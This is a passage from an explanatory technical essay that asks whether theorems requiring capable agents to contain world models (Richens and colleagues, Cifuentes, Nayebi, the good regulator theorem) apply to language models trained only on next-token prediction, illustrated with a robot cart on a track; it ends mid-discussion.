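# Do theorems that require agents to have world models apply to systems trained only to predict?

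## What do the theorems claim, and what is a pure predictor?

In AI research, a world model is the information a system carries about how its surroundings change and how its own actions would affect them. Engineers sometimes build a world model into a system, but more often they train the system on results alone. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a system trained this way must have acquired a world model if it performs well. Several theorems since 2024 show that certain kinds of agent must have one. In the best known, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a model of its environment encoded in its choices.

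Agents choose actions, but developers first train the large language models behind chatbots to predict the next piece of recorded text. That training never rewards a model for the effects of its output.

Suppose a warehouse runs a robot cart whose controller accepts instructions and carries out nearly all of them. The warehouse logs every instruction, position and movement, and an engineer trains a language model on thousands of these logs, only to continue them accurately. The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns the controller, and implies that an outsider could use the controller's choices alone to work out how the track responds to the motors. The question is whether anything follows for the language model, which was trained on a record of the same events but whose output has never moved a cart.

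The answer has some practical importance because certain proposals for safe AI avoid agents and rely on passive oracles, which answer questions but do not act. Richens and colleagues describe such oracles in passing as essentially world models, but their theorem is about agents and does not establish that.

### States, actions and goals

A small environment from *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) illustrates the basic terms. It can be pictured as a cart on a track with five positions, numbered −2 to 2. The cart's position is the **state**. At each step, a controller chooses one of two **actions**, L or R. R moves the cart one position right with probability p_R and otherwise leaves it where it is. L moves it left in the same way, with probability p_L. At the right end, R instead returns the cart to the centre with probability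 p_R, and at the left end, L returns it to the centre with probability p_L. Cifuentes leaves the two probabilities open, and this report sets p_R to 0.8 and p_L to 0.6.

The **transition function**, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. For the cart, P(1 | 0, R) = 0.8 and P(0 | 0, R) = 0.2. The full table has 50 entries (five states, two actions, five possible next states), of which 20 are above zero. The two motor probabilities determine every entry.

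A **policy** is a rule that maps what has happened so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A **goal-conditioned policy** also takes a stated goal as input and may act differently for each goal. Richens and colleagues build goals out of sub-goals, each of which must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. The **goal depth**, n, is the number of sub-goals the agent must meet in sequence. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, in which case its depth is that of the longest one. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

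Suppose the cart starts at the centre and has a goal of depth two, which is to reach either end and then be back at the centre on the very next step. A policy of always pressing R eventually reaches the right-hand end and has one attempt at the return, so it succeeds with probability 0.8. Always pressing L succeeds with probability 0.6, and no policy beats 0.8. **Regret**, δ, is the fraction by which a policy's chance of reaching a goal falls short of the best achievable chance, so the leftward policy has a regret of 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. An agent is competent, in the sense Richens and colleagues need, if its regret is at most some δ for every goal up to depth n. If an optimal controller heads right on this goal, its choice shows that p_R is at least as large as p_L, and the proofs use choices of this kind.

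A **world model** is an approximation P̂ of the transition function with bounded error: |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε for every state, action and next state. Some common uses of the term are looser. Researchers who recover the position of a board game from a neural network's internal activity often say they have found a world model, when they have found a representation of the current state. Such a representation could record that the cart is at position 2 without including what R does there.

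The term "world model" has no settled definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the concept loosely defined. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reserves the term for models that include the effects of actions, which excludes models that only predict pixels or tokens. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that much weaker senses should also be allowed. Here, "world model" without a qualifier means the transition function, because that is what the 2025 theorem yields.

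Richens and colleagues prove that the agent "contains" a world model in the sense that someone who can query its policy can compute P̂ from the replies. They don't claim that the agent consults such a model when it plans.

### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A cart log might read "goal, 0, R, 1, R, 2, R, 0". At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to lower its **log loss**, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Assigning 0.8 to the right token gives a loss of 0.22 (with natural logarithms), and assigning 0.5 gives 0.69. If the cart moves on 80% of its presses of R, a model that always assigns a probability of 0.8 to moving has an average loss of 0.50, and any other probability gives a higher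 average. In general, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

A **base model** is a language model at the end of this stage, called pretraining. **Post-training** covers all later training, including imitation of chosen answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its outputs. A **pure predictor** is a system trained only to give accurate probabilities for the next item in recorded data, without reward for the effects of its outputs. A base model fits this definition, unlike a finished chatbot.

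The cart logs contain two kinds of token, positions and actions. The token after "0, R" is a position, and the best forecast gives "1" a probability of 0.8, which is an entry of the transition function. The token after a position is an action, and the best forecast is the frequency with which the logged controllers pressed R in that situation, given the goal and everything earlier in the log. A policy that puts 0.9 on R presses R nine times in ten, whereas a predictor's 0.9 is a forecast of what the logged controller did. If the logged controllers steered badly, an accurate predictor forecasts bad steering, and this doesn't increase its log loss.

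Cart logs are also unusually complete, since they record the full state and the action taken at every step. Ordinary text mentions actions and their results in passing and leaves out most of the state. Even cart logs contain no data on the effect of an action at a position where no controller ever tried it.

### From regulators to goal-reaching agents

The idea that good control requires a model is much older than the 2025 theorem. Its best-known form is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). The theorem is about regulators, which respond to a system to keep outcomes steady. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's flight is part of the system, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and together they determine whether the shot hits. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy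 of the outcomes, a measure of how widely they scatter, is as low as possible.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state of the system, mixes two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more likely would reduce the scatter, so this regulator is not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one response for each state works just as well, and makes the response a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system. They concede that an optimal regulator need not be a model in this sense, but they call the exceptions "unnecessarily complex".

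Conant and Ashby prove much less than their title claims. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that he had perhaps never come across a mathematics paper with such a misleading title and summary. His two main complaints are that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct, and that the definition of a model is so weak that a device that copies its input to its output qualifies. Richens and colleagues add that a policy that takes the same action in every state would also qualify. On their reading, the theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, an entropy-minimising agent has a deterministic policy, which is poor evidence of a model.

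Wentworth's repair changes the problem so that a model has work to do. The regulator receives a first batch of data, stores some of it, and then receives a second batch which determines what problem it must solve. He imposes four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions, measured by expected utility.
- Information arrives in more than one batch, so the regulator must carry some of it forward.
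- Storage is costly, and the regulator keeps the least information compatible with optimal decisions.
- The later problems are varied enough that, for any two different probability distributions over the system's state, at least one problem has a different best response under each.

Under these conditions, the stored information is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over the system's state given the first batch of data. The memory must distinguish batches that support different posteriors, because some later problem will require a different response for each. Distinguishing batches that support the same posterior would waste storage. The argument depends on the variety of problems, much as the 2025 theorem depends on the variety of goals. But it recovers a belief about the current state, not a transition function.

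Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) offer a second repair in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They require only that a regulator keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states, as a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. The result is very general because it requires very little of the model, which depends partly on how the observer describes the system and may be trivial.

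Control engineers separately reached a firmer result. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) considered controllers that must keep a system on target even when its parameters shift slightly. They proved that such a controller needs feedback of the quantity it regulates and an internal copy of the dynamics of the outside signals it must follow or cancel. One example is the integrator, which adds up past error. Once the error is zero, its output stays constant, reproducing the behaviour of the constant target it tracks.

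Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, later restated the principle for plain sets and functions. If the controller reacts to the outside only when there is error, and the error is zero, then the controller must be reproducing the outside signal's course internally. He also assumes that the whole system settles down from any starting point, and that the controller's state reveals the signal's state. He compares the source of the signal to an orchestra, and the controller and the machinery it controls to an attentive but passive audience. This resembles prediction more than the good regulator theorem does in one respect, because the controller copies a process it does not influence. But the premise requires a controller that tracks the signal perfectly, and a predictor of a partly random record cannot bring its error to zero.

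The recent theorems replace regulation with broader tests of competence. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, test a decision-maker against changes in its environment, and Richens and colleagues then test an agent against new goals. Two papers relax the assumptions of the second result. Cifuentes (2026) allows random choices and hidden states, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, drop the requirement of many goals and calculate how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals about the environment.

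| Work | System named in the premise | What the theorem yields |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Decision-maker with low regret under many changes to the process behind its data | Approximate causal model of that process |
| Richens and colleagues | Goal-conditioned policy, deterministic, with full sight of the state and bounded regret on every goal up to depth n | Approximate transition function |
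| Cifuentes | Goal-conditioned policy that may choose at random or see only part of the state | World model, with a weaker accuracy guarantee for random policies |
| Nayebi | Goal-conditioned policy with low average regret on a set of test goals | Approximate transition function; with hidden states, a memory that separates histories with different futures |
| Harwood and colleagues | Optimal maximiser of one reward | n log m bits about an environment with n states and m actions |

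In the last row, n is the number of states, not goal depth. In an environment the size of the cart's, with five states and two actions, pursuing one goal well would reveal 5 bits of information about the environment, assuming every possible environment of that size was equally likely beforehand. That is very little, since a full description takes 40 independent probabilities. The stronger conclusions depend on a broad range of goals. Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish things its goals never test.

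### Two separate questions

Most of these premises describe a system that acts. Richens and Everitt's result is an exception, since its decision-maker may be a classifier with no influence on its environment, though it must handle interventions that ordinary training data need not contain. Whether the theorems apply to a base model therefore depends partly on whether a system that outputs next-token probabilities has actions, goals and regret as the theorems define them. It also depends on whether the system's regret is low enough over enough goals.

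The theorems give sufficient conditions for a world model, so a system that doesn't meet them may still have one. The ideal predictor of cart logs is an example. It assigns probability 0.8 to "1" after "0, R" because that is the accurate forecast. Its forecasts are also accurate for every other combination of position and action that the logs cover, so its outputs contain the transition function for those combinations. We can show this without a theorem about agents. No such short argument exists for a model trained on ordinary text, which leaves out most of the state, so the case for a world model there has to rest on theorems about prediction and experiments with trained networks.

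The two questions become harder to separate once the engineer connects the log model to the motors, because the cart then does whatever the model predicts a controller would do next.

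## How does the proof extract a world model from an agent's choices?

In the proof by Richens and colleagues, an outsider recovers the transition function by giving the agent different goals and recording its first action for each. The outsider works on one transition at a time, offering a series of either-or goals whose two options differ in how often the transition must occur, and noting where in the series the agent's preference changes.

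### The theorem

The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment and the agent:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- It is **stationary**, meaning that the transition probabilities don't change over time.
- It is **communicating**, meaning that some sequence of actions gives a chance of getting from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state at every step.
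- The agent has a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.
- Its regret is at most δ on every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1.

Under these assumptions, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or comes closer to the best achievable performance. For a transition with probability 0.7 and an agent with no regret, the bound is 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.01 at depth 4,201. An agent that manages only a tenth of the best achievable success rate (δ = 0.9) has to maintain that rate on goals up to depth 42,001 for the bound to fall to 0.01. For any fixed δ below 1, the error goes to zero as the goal depth n grows, so even a very unreliable agent encodes an accurate model if it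 stays within that δ on deep enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, Richens and colleagues derive a tighter bound, of order δ/√n + 1/n.

The bound is loose for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at depth 21 is about 0.01, ten times the probability, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible. The permitted error is zero for transitions that always or never happen. At depth one the formula gives no bound, and a second theorem in the same paper shows that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model.

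### Ten tries and a first press

Suppose that wear on the cart's motor has lowered p_R from 0.8 to 0.7, and an outsider wants to recover P(1 | 0, R), the probability that pressing R at the centre moves the cart to position 1. The outsider picks a number of tries, say ten, and a threshold k, and gives the controller this goal:

- *either* press R now, and then, in ten tries at pressing R from the centre, reach position 1 at most k times;
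- *or* press L now, and then, in ten such tries, reach position 1 more than k times.

The first press commits the controller to one half of the goal, because pressing R rules out the second half and pressing L rules out the first. Either way, the controller then brings the cart to the centre, presses R, and repeats until it has made ten tries. In the theorem, each try counts as two sub-goals (be at the centre and press R, then be at position 1 or elsewhere) and the first press counts as one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21.

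The papers use n for different things. Richens and colleagues use it for the depth in their theorem but for the number of tries in their proof, and Nayebi also uses it for the number of tries. Below, n is the depth and N is the number of tries, so n = 2N + 1.

The proof next has to show that the best achievable chance of success depends only on the probability the outsider wants to know, not on how hard it is to move around the environment. This step needs the communicating assumption, which guarantees that from any state some action has a chance of bringing the agent a step closer to the centre. A failed attempt takes time, but the goals have no deadline, so an agent that keeps trying gets back to the centre with probability 1. Richens and colleagues make this rigorous by adding an imaginary action that returns the agent at once. An extra action cannot lower the best achievable chance of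 success, so the best chance in the enlarged environment is an upper limit for the real one. An agent that keeps trying to walk back reaches that limit in the real environment.

The ten tries are then like ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, and the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The table shows the thresholds around the point where the best first press changes.

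| Threshold k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first press | Regret from the other press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | L | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | L | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | R | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | R | 0.82 |

An optimal controller presses L for every threshold up to 6 and R from 7 upwards, so the switch point, k\*, is 7. This is the median number of successes, which for a binomial distribution is within one of the average, N × P. The controller's preference changes between 6 and 7, so the outsider takes the midpoint and divides it by the number of tries, which gives (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. The true value is 0.7. More tries would give a finer estimate.

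The last column shows what happens when the controller is less than optimal. If its regret is below 0.38, it cannot make the wrong press at any threshold, so it still switches at exactly 7. If its regret can reach 0.5, it may err at 6 or 7 but not at 5 or 8, so the outsider could find the switch at 6, 7 or 8 and estimate 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. As the number of tries, N, grows, the range of thresholds where the controller may err widens roughly in proportion to √N but narrows as a share of N, which is why the error in the theorem falls with the square root of the depth.

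The proof also uses the other assumptions. Stationarity gives all ten tries the same probability, and the second action gives the controller two presses to choose between. Determinism makes the first press a clear answer, and seeing the full state lets the controller detect when the cart is at the centre.

The outsider repeats the procedure for each of the cart's 50 transitions. Ten tries give ten thresholds at which both halves of the goal are possible, so 500 goals cover the whole transition function. Richens and colleagues state their theorem for agents that are competent on every goal up to depth n, but they note that the proof uses the regret bound only on this small family of goals. They expect that many other families would also work. If the controller switches only once, the outsider can find the switch point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about four goals per transition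 instead of ten.

### What it means for a policy to contain a model

If the same policy met the regret bound in two environments, the outsider would compute the same P̂ for both, so the two transition functions could differ by no more than the sum of the permitted errors. A policy that is competent on these goals is therefore specific to its environment, and whatever process produced the policy must have supplied information about that environment's transition function.

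The proof doesn't show how the agent uses the information. An engineer who knew that p_R was 0.7 could fill a lookup table with the right first press for each goal, add a routine for returning to the centre, and install both in the cart. The outsider could then recover 0.65 from a device that never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues make no claim about planning or any deeper claim about what the agent knows. The conference proceedings list the work with a different title and fewer authors, as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*. The word "need" suggests that the agent relies on the model, which the theorem doesn't prove.

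The result also doesn't show where the model is inside the agent. To study a neural network's internals, researchers usually train a second, small model, called a probe, to read some feature of the environment from the network's activations. The outsider in the theorem needs only the policy, so the method works even when a company keeps the network's weights private. Since the activations determine the policy, the information must be somewhere in them. But a probe can also find an accurate model in an agent that plans badly with it, whose regret would be too high for the theorem to apply.

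The regret bound matters because the procedure gives an answer for any policy. If a controller always pressed L, whatever the threshold, the outsider would estimate P(1 | 0, R) at 0.95. The bound excludes this controller, which always fails when k is 10 because nobody can succeed more than ten times in ten tries. The outsider can't compute regret to check the bound, because that requires the best achievable chance of success, which depends on the transition function the outsider is trying to find. The outsider must therefore know from some other source that the agent is competent.

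This dependence on real success separates the result from older representation theorems, such as the one in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*. Savage showed that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs, but those beliefs may be entirely false. Richens and colleagues note that one could attribute beliefs and a utility function even to a purely random policy. Their theorem recovers the true dynamics because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. A variant assumes success as the agent itself judges it, and recovers the agent's subjective model instead.

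### An experiment with imperfect agents

Real agents rarely have bounded regret on every goal. An agent may handle most goals well but fail completely at a few, and a single complete failure makes δ equal to 1 and the error bound infinite. Richens and colleagues therefore tested whether the method still worked on such agents.

They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent learned from a record of 500 to 10,000 random actions, and they trained ten agents for each length. They then queried the agents with a simpler type of goal, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a transition has probability 0.7, the probability of ten successes in a row is 0.028, compared with 0.09 for two failures and 0.027 for three. An optimal agent therefore switches from choosing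 the failures to choosing the successes when the run of failures grows from two to three. The outsider again takes the midpoint, 2.5, and solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^2.5 to get an estimate of about 0.72.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, at every depth tested. The recovered models were nonetheless fairly accurate:

| Steps of training data | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
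|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Asking about deeper goals reduced the error at first and then made almost no difference. The remaining error came from the agents themselves. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent trained on 500 steps had seen each combination about five times on average, and no method of questioning could extract more than it had learned. Agents trained on more data also stayed competent on deeper goals. The mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret was still 0.04 or less. The theorem predicts the same relationship for agents that do satisfy its assumptions.

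The agents in this experiment had explicit world models. Each estimated the transition function from its data and chose between the two runs by comparing their probabilities under that estimate. The extraction method used only these choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether choices reveal a model when the agent's competence is uneven. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one, so the argument relies entirely on the theorem for that claim.

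*World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the same problem of uneven competence with a separate guarantee for each transition. Each guarantee requires low regret only on goals that isolate that transition, so failure elsewhere doesn't affect it. The paper also focuses on agents that are very good at short goals, rather than agents with high regret whose competence extends to extremely long goals.

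### Agents that choose at random

Cifuentes removes the assumption that the policy is deterministic. If the controller chooses at random, the outsider learns little from one press and needs the probability of each press. The outsider can either read that probability from the policy directly or estimate it by giving the controller the same goal many times.

The controller can also do passably well without any information by acting at random. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to decide its first press, whatever the threshold, and then carries out the ten tries properly. The chances of the two halves add up to 1, so it succeeds half the time. The best achievable chance is at most 1, so the controller's regret is at most 1/2. It would behave the same way if p_R were 0.2, so the outsider learns nothing from its behaviour.

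This is why Cifuentes requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that meets this condition must put more than half its probability on the better press whenever the two halves of the goal are far enough apart. The outsider finds the highest threshold at which L is still at least as probable as R, and divides by N. The error of this estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)B / N ) + 2B/(3N) + 1/N, where B = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

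The error still falls with the square root of the number of tries, but the guarantee is weaker. For P = 0.7 and ten tries, the bound for an agent with no regret is 0.32, compared with 0.145 in the deterministic case. At δ = 0.4, the bounds are 0.49 and 0.19. The weaker bound grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2, while the deterministic bound remains finite for every δ below 1. Cifuentes finds this natural and compares it to primality testing, where randomised methods rely on less number theory than the best-known deterministic method.

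### Agents that cannot see the state

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments where the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. For example, the controller's first presses still reveal p_R even if the cart's position sensor doesn't work and the controller cannot tell when the cart is at the centre.

This is because the goals require no skill in steering. A controller that presses buttons at random will eventually press R at the centre ten times, and each of those tries succeeds with probability 0.7 whether or not the controller detects the result. Random pressing is therefore an optimal way to carry out either half of the goal. Only the choice of first press matters, and to make it well the controller needs information about p_R, which it must have got from somewhere other than its dead sensor.

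Cifuentes points out two features of the set-up that make this work. First, the goals refer to the cart's true position, so the controller can achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to sensor readings, a controller with a dead sensor could be optimal without any information about the motors. Second, the goals have no deadline, and the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The theorem therefore covers blind agents only if something other than the agent checks the true state and doesn't penalize delay.

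### Simpler goals

The original proof's either-or goals are much longer in the formal language than in English. "At most seven successes in ten tries" has to be written as a list of every qualifying sequence of successes and failures. With ten tries, the two halves of a goal together contain 1,024 sequences, and each further try doubles that number.

Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. The goals in the experiment have the same form. For deterministic policies with δ below 1/2, the error shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, which is much faster than 1/√N for an agent with some fixed regret. It shrinks faster because each extra success or failure multiplies the chance of a run by a constant factor, so a given regret shifts the switch point by only a few steps, however long the runs are. In goals like the ten-try one, the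 same regret leaves the switch point uncertain over a range that grows with √N. The improvement is limited to agents with some regret, because the original theorem's tighter estimate is already of the order of 1/N for an optimal agent.

The regret assumption is hard to test over long runs. Regret is a fraction of the best achievable chance of success, which is tiny when the run is long. A run of 100 successes, each with probability 0.7, has a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁶. To satisfy the assumption, an agent must choose correctly between two outcomes this unlikely, but nobody could measure its regret by running it because it would essentially never succeed. Researchers could check its choices against a known transition function, as Richens and colleagues did in their experiment, but outside a simulation the function is usually unknown.

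### Average regret

Nayebi requires a bound on average regret over the diagnostic goals, rather than on regret for every goal, and again allows random policies. The proof starts from a formula for how much regret a wrong choice causes.

Take an either-or goal whose likelier half has a chance of 1/2 + m, so that the other half has a chance of 1/2 − m. The number m is the margin. If the agent puts probability w on the less likely half and otherwise performs perfectly, it succeeds with probability 1/2 + m − 2mw. Dividing the shortfall, 2mw, by the best achievable chance, 1/2 + m, gives

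δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

At the threshold of 6 in the cart example, m is 0.15 and the multiplier of w is 0.46, which matches the table's regret for an agent that always makes the wrong press. An agent whose regret on this goal is 0.1 can therefore make the wrong press with probability at most 0.22. This limit still holds if the agent also makes mistakes on some of the tries, because those mistakes raise its regret for the same w. When the margin is close to zero, the two presses are almost equally good, so a limit on regret hardly restricts the choice.

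Instead of looking for a single switch point, Nayebi adds up the probabilities. Let q_k be the probability of the first press that commits the agent to "at most k". The estimate is

P̂ = ( Σ (1 − q_k) − 1/2 ) / N, with the sum running from k = 0 to N.

Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. For an optimal controller, 1 − q_k is 1 for the seven thresholds from 0 to 6 and 0 afterwards, so the estimate is again 0.65. Occasional wrong presses near the switch point change the estimate only slightly. If the controller pressed the wrong button 30% of the time at threshold 6 and 10% of the time at threshold 7, the sum would be 6.8 and the estimate 0.63.

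The resulting bound on the mean error has two main parts. The first covers close calls, where the margin is small and the agent may choose freely, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The second is the average regret multiplied by a constant that depends on which goals count as close calls. If these are the goals with a margin below 1/4, the constant is 1.5, so an average regret of 0.05 adds 0.075 to the bound.

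That second part does not shrink as the goals get deeper, which is the main drawback of using an average. In the original theorem, an agent with high regret still had to encode an accurate model if it was competent at deep enough goals. But an agent with low average regret can be perfect on most transitions and hopeless on the rest. The result fits the experiment much better than the original theorem does, because those agents had low average regret but failed completely on particular goals.

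Averaging also weakens the guarantee in large environments. Nayebi averages over every combination of state, action and next state, and in most environments nearly all of those combinations never occur. Suppose there are 1,000 states and each action has a handful of possible outcomes. An agent that always bets on "at most k", as if no transition ever happened, would be right about almost every combination, and its average regret on long goals would be about 0.001. The model recovered from it would assign zero probability to every transition. Its mean error would also be 0.001, because the true probabilities for each state and action add up to 1 across 1,000 entries. The theorem holds here but guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee is informative only if the average regret is small compared with 1 divided by the number of states, or if the test goals concentrate on transitions that can happen.

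Nayebi also specifies that if choosing an action in the environment amounts to imposing it from outside, the recovered model gives the effects of each action, which is an interventional prediction. The model does not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, a device might have two buttons, a light and a hidden coin toss. In one version, either button turns on the light if the coin lands heads. In the other, the first button still works on heads, but the second works on tails. Each button turns on the light half the time in both versions, so the transition functions are identical. But if someone pressed the first button and the light came on, pressing the second button instead would also have turned it on in one version and would have left it off in the other.

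### Memory and hidden states

Unlike Cifuentes, Nayebi handles hidden states by stating the goals in terms of what the agent can observe. Each test consists of a fixed series of actions and a set of readings that count as success. The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, the actions are carried out, and the readings settle the bet.

Suppose the cart's sensor reports only whether the cart is at the centre. In two histories, the cart starts at the centre and the sensor reads "not centre" after one press, but the controller presses L in the first and R in the second. The cart is then at −1 in the first history and at 1 in the second. If the test is to press R once and see whether the cart is at the centre, the chance of success is 0.7 in the first and zero in the second. A controller that remembers only the latest reading must bet the same way in both. Its best policy is always to bet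 against success, which gives a regret of 0.57 in the first history and zero in the second, an average of 0.29. An agent with lower average regret on this pair must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

The general theorem has the same form. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets by a clear margin, an agent that merges them in memory must have at least a certain amount of regret. Low regret therefore requires a memory that separates histories according to what they imply about the future. Nayebi derives several corollaries, including that two agents' memory states must correspond one to one if both agents have vanishing regret on the same complete set of tests and neither remembers more than the tests require.

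Simple bets don't reveal the actual probabilities. Nayebi proves this with an environment that has a hidden initial state. With probability r, every reading the agent sees is 0, and otherwise every reading is 1. If r is above 1/2, the best bet on any test is the one that favours a sequence of zeros. An agent optimal for r = 0.6 would therefore make the same bets on every test as an agent optimal for r = 0.9, so an outsider could not tell which environment either agent was suited to.

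The outsider solves this by offering the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of winning, and varying λ. If the agent bets on the test at λ = 0.65 but enters the lottery at λ = 0.75, it puts the probability of winning the bet somewhere between the two. With enough values of λ, the outsider can infer the probabilities to any desired accuracy from the choices of an agent with low average regret. The cart example used the same principle. Raising k from 0 to 10 gave a series of thresholds that turned yes-or-no answers into a number.

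The example with r also shows why Nayebi holds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If every goal in a family has the same best action in two environments, a single policy is optimal in both, and we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which one it is in. Similarly, on every goal about pressing R from the centre, the cart's controller can use L to bring the cart back, which eventually works whether p_L is 0.6 or 0.01. A controller tested only on those goals could be optimal on all of them without containing any information about how well the leftward motor works.

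## Does a next-token predictor fit the theorems' definition of an agent?

The theorems require an environment whose states respond to actions, and an agent that reaches most of the goals it receives. A base model takes earlier tokens as context and assigns a probability to each possible next token. None of these is obviously an environment or a goal, so anyone who wants to apply the theorems must first decide what to treat as the environment, the actions and the goals.

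There are three plausible ways to fit a next-token predictor to the theorems' definition of an agent. The first treats the text as the environment and each token the model emits as an action. The second treats low log loss as the goal. In the third, the environment is whatever responds to the tokens, such as a user, a software tool or a warehouse cart, and the prompt states the goal.

| What the theorems need | Text as the environment | Low log loss as the goal | Something that answers |
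|---|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far | The text so far | The condition of the cart, user or machine |
| Action | Emitting a token | Giving a forecast | Emitting a token that the other side acts on |
| Transition function | The token joins the text | The record continues, whatever the forecast | How the other side responds |
| A route from every state to every other | No | No | Depends on the other side |
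| Many goals | None specified | One | As many as a prompt can express |
| Bounded regret | Undefined without goals | Undefined, since log loss has no success or failure | Open |

### Text as the environment

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion piece, models text as the environment. It argues against treating language models and world models as rivals, and describes language models as a "degenerate special case" of world models. In this setup, a state is any finite sequence of tokens, an action is the choice of one token, and the transition function appends that token to the sequence. The language model supplies the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

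Suppose the theorem of Richens and colleagues applied here, and an outsider recovered the transition function from a model trained on cart logs. The outsider would learn that emitting R after "goal, 0" produces "goal, 0, R". The estimate would be exact, since the theorem's error bound is zero for transitions that always happen. But the outsider already knew this, because it follows from how we defined the environment. The outsider would recover the same function from a model trained on French novels, or from one with random weights.

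The cart's motor probability, p_R, appears in the policy, not in this transition function. After "0, R", a well-trained model gives "1" a probability of 0.8, and emitting "1" counts here as one of the model's own actions. Dubois notes that "all content is in the policy" and that the language model acts as simulator and agent at once. The theorem derives a transition function from a policy, so in this case it would take an informative policy and return the rule for appending tokens. For evidence of a richer world model, Dubois cites experiments on the hidden activations of trained networks.

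The theorem's assumptions about the environment also fail. The theorem requires the environment to be communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. Contexts only grow, so no token leads from "goal, 0, R" back to "goal, 0". The theorem also requires a finite number of states, but there are infinitely many token sequences.

The proof only works if the agent can return to an earlier state. Its ten tries require the agent to return to the same state ten times, but a growing context never repeats, so no policy can achieve a goal that requires a second visit. Because the best achievable probability is zero, every policy satisfies the regret bound for that goal, including one that picks tokens at random. Nayebi excludes such goals as trivially unsatisfiable.

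Reducing the ten tries to one doesn't help much. In the cart example, the first press only signalled a choice, and the controller could then go anywhere. Here the first token stays in the context permanently, so at most one of the two opening tokens can lead to any particular longer context. The model's choice could show which token that is, but not how probable anything is.

We can make the environment meet the theorem's conditions by defining the state as the last few tokens, with each new token pushing out the oldest. The number of states is then finite, and we can get from any window to any other by typing out the new one. The cart logs use eight different tokens (the goal marker, five positions and two actions), so a window of ten tokens has 8¹⁰ possible states, just over a billion. Even with this definition, we know every transition in advance, and none of them is p_R. The agent also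 needs to receive a goal, which can only go in the prompt. After ten more tokens, the goal has dropped out of the window.

### Low log loss as the goal

Training a base model enforces one objective, low log loss. If that is the goal, the model's action is its forecast, a set of probabilities for the next token. During training, the next token comes from recorded text, regardless of the forecast. Nayebi assumes that in at least one state the choice of action changes the probabilities of what happens next. Recorded text never meets this condition, so a world model would have no effects of actions to describe.

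Log loss is also a single goal, fixed before training starts, and the model never receives it as an input. The extraction procedure changes the goal and looks for the point where behaviour switches, which is impossible when there is only one goal.

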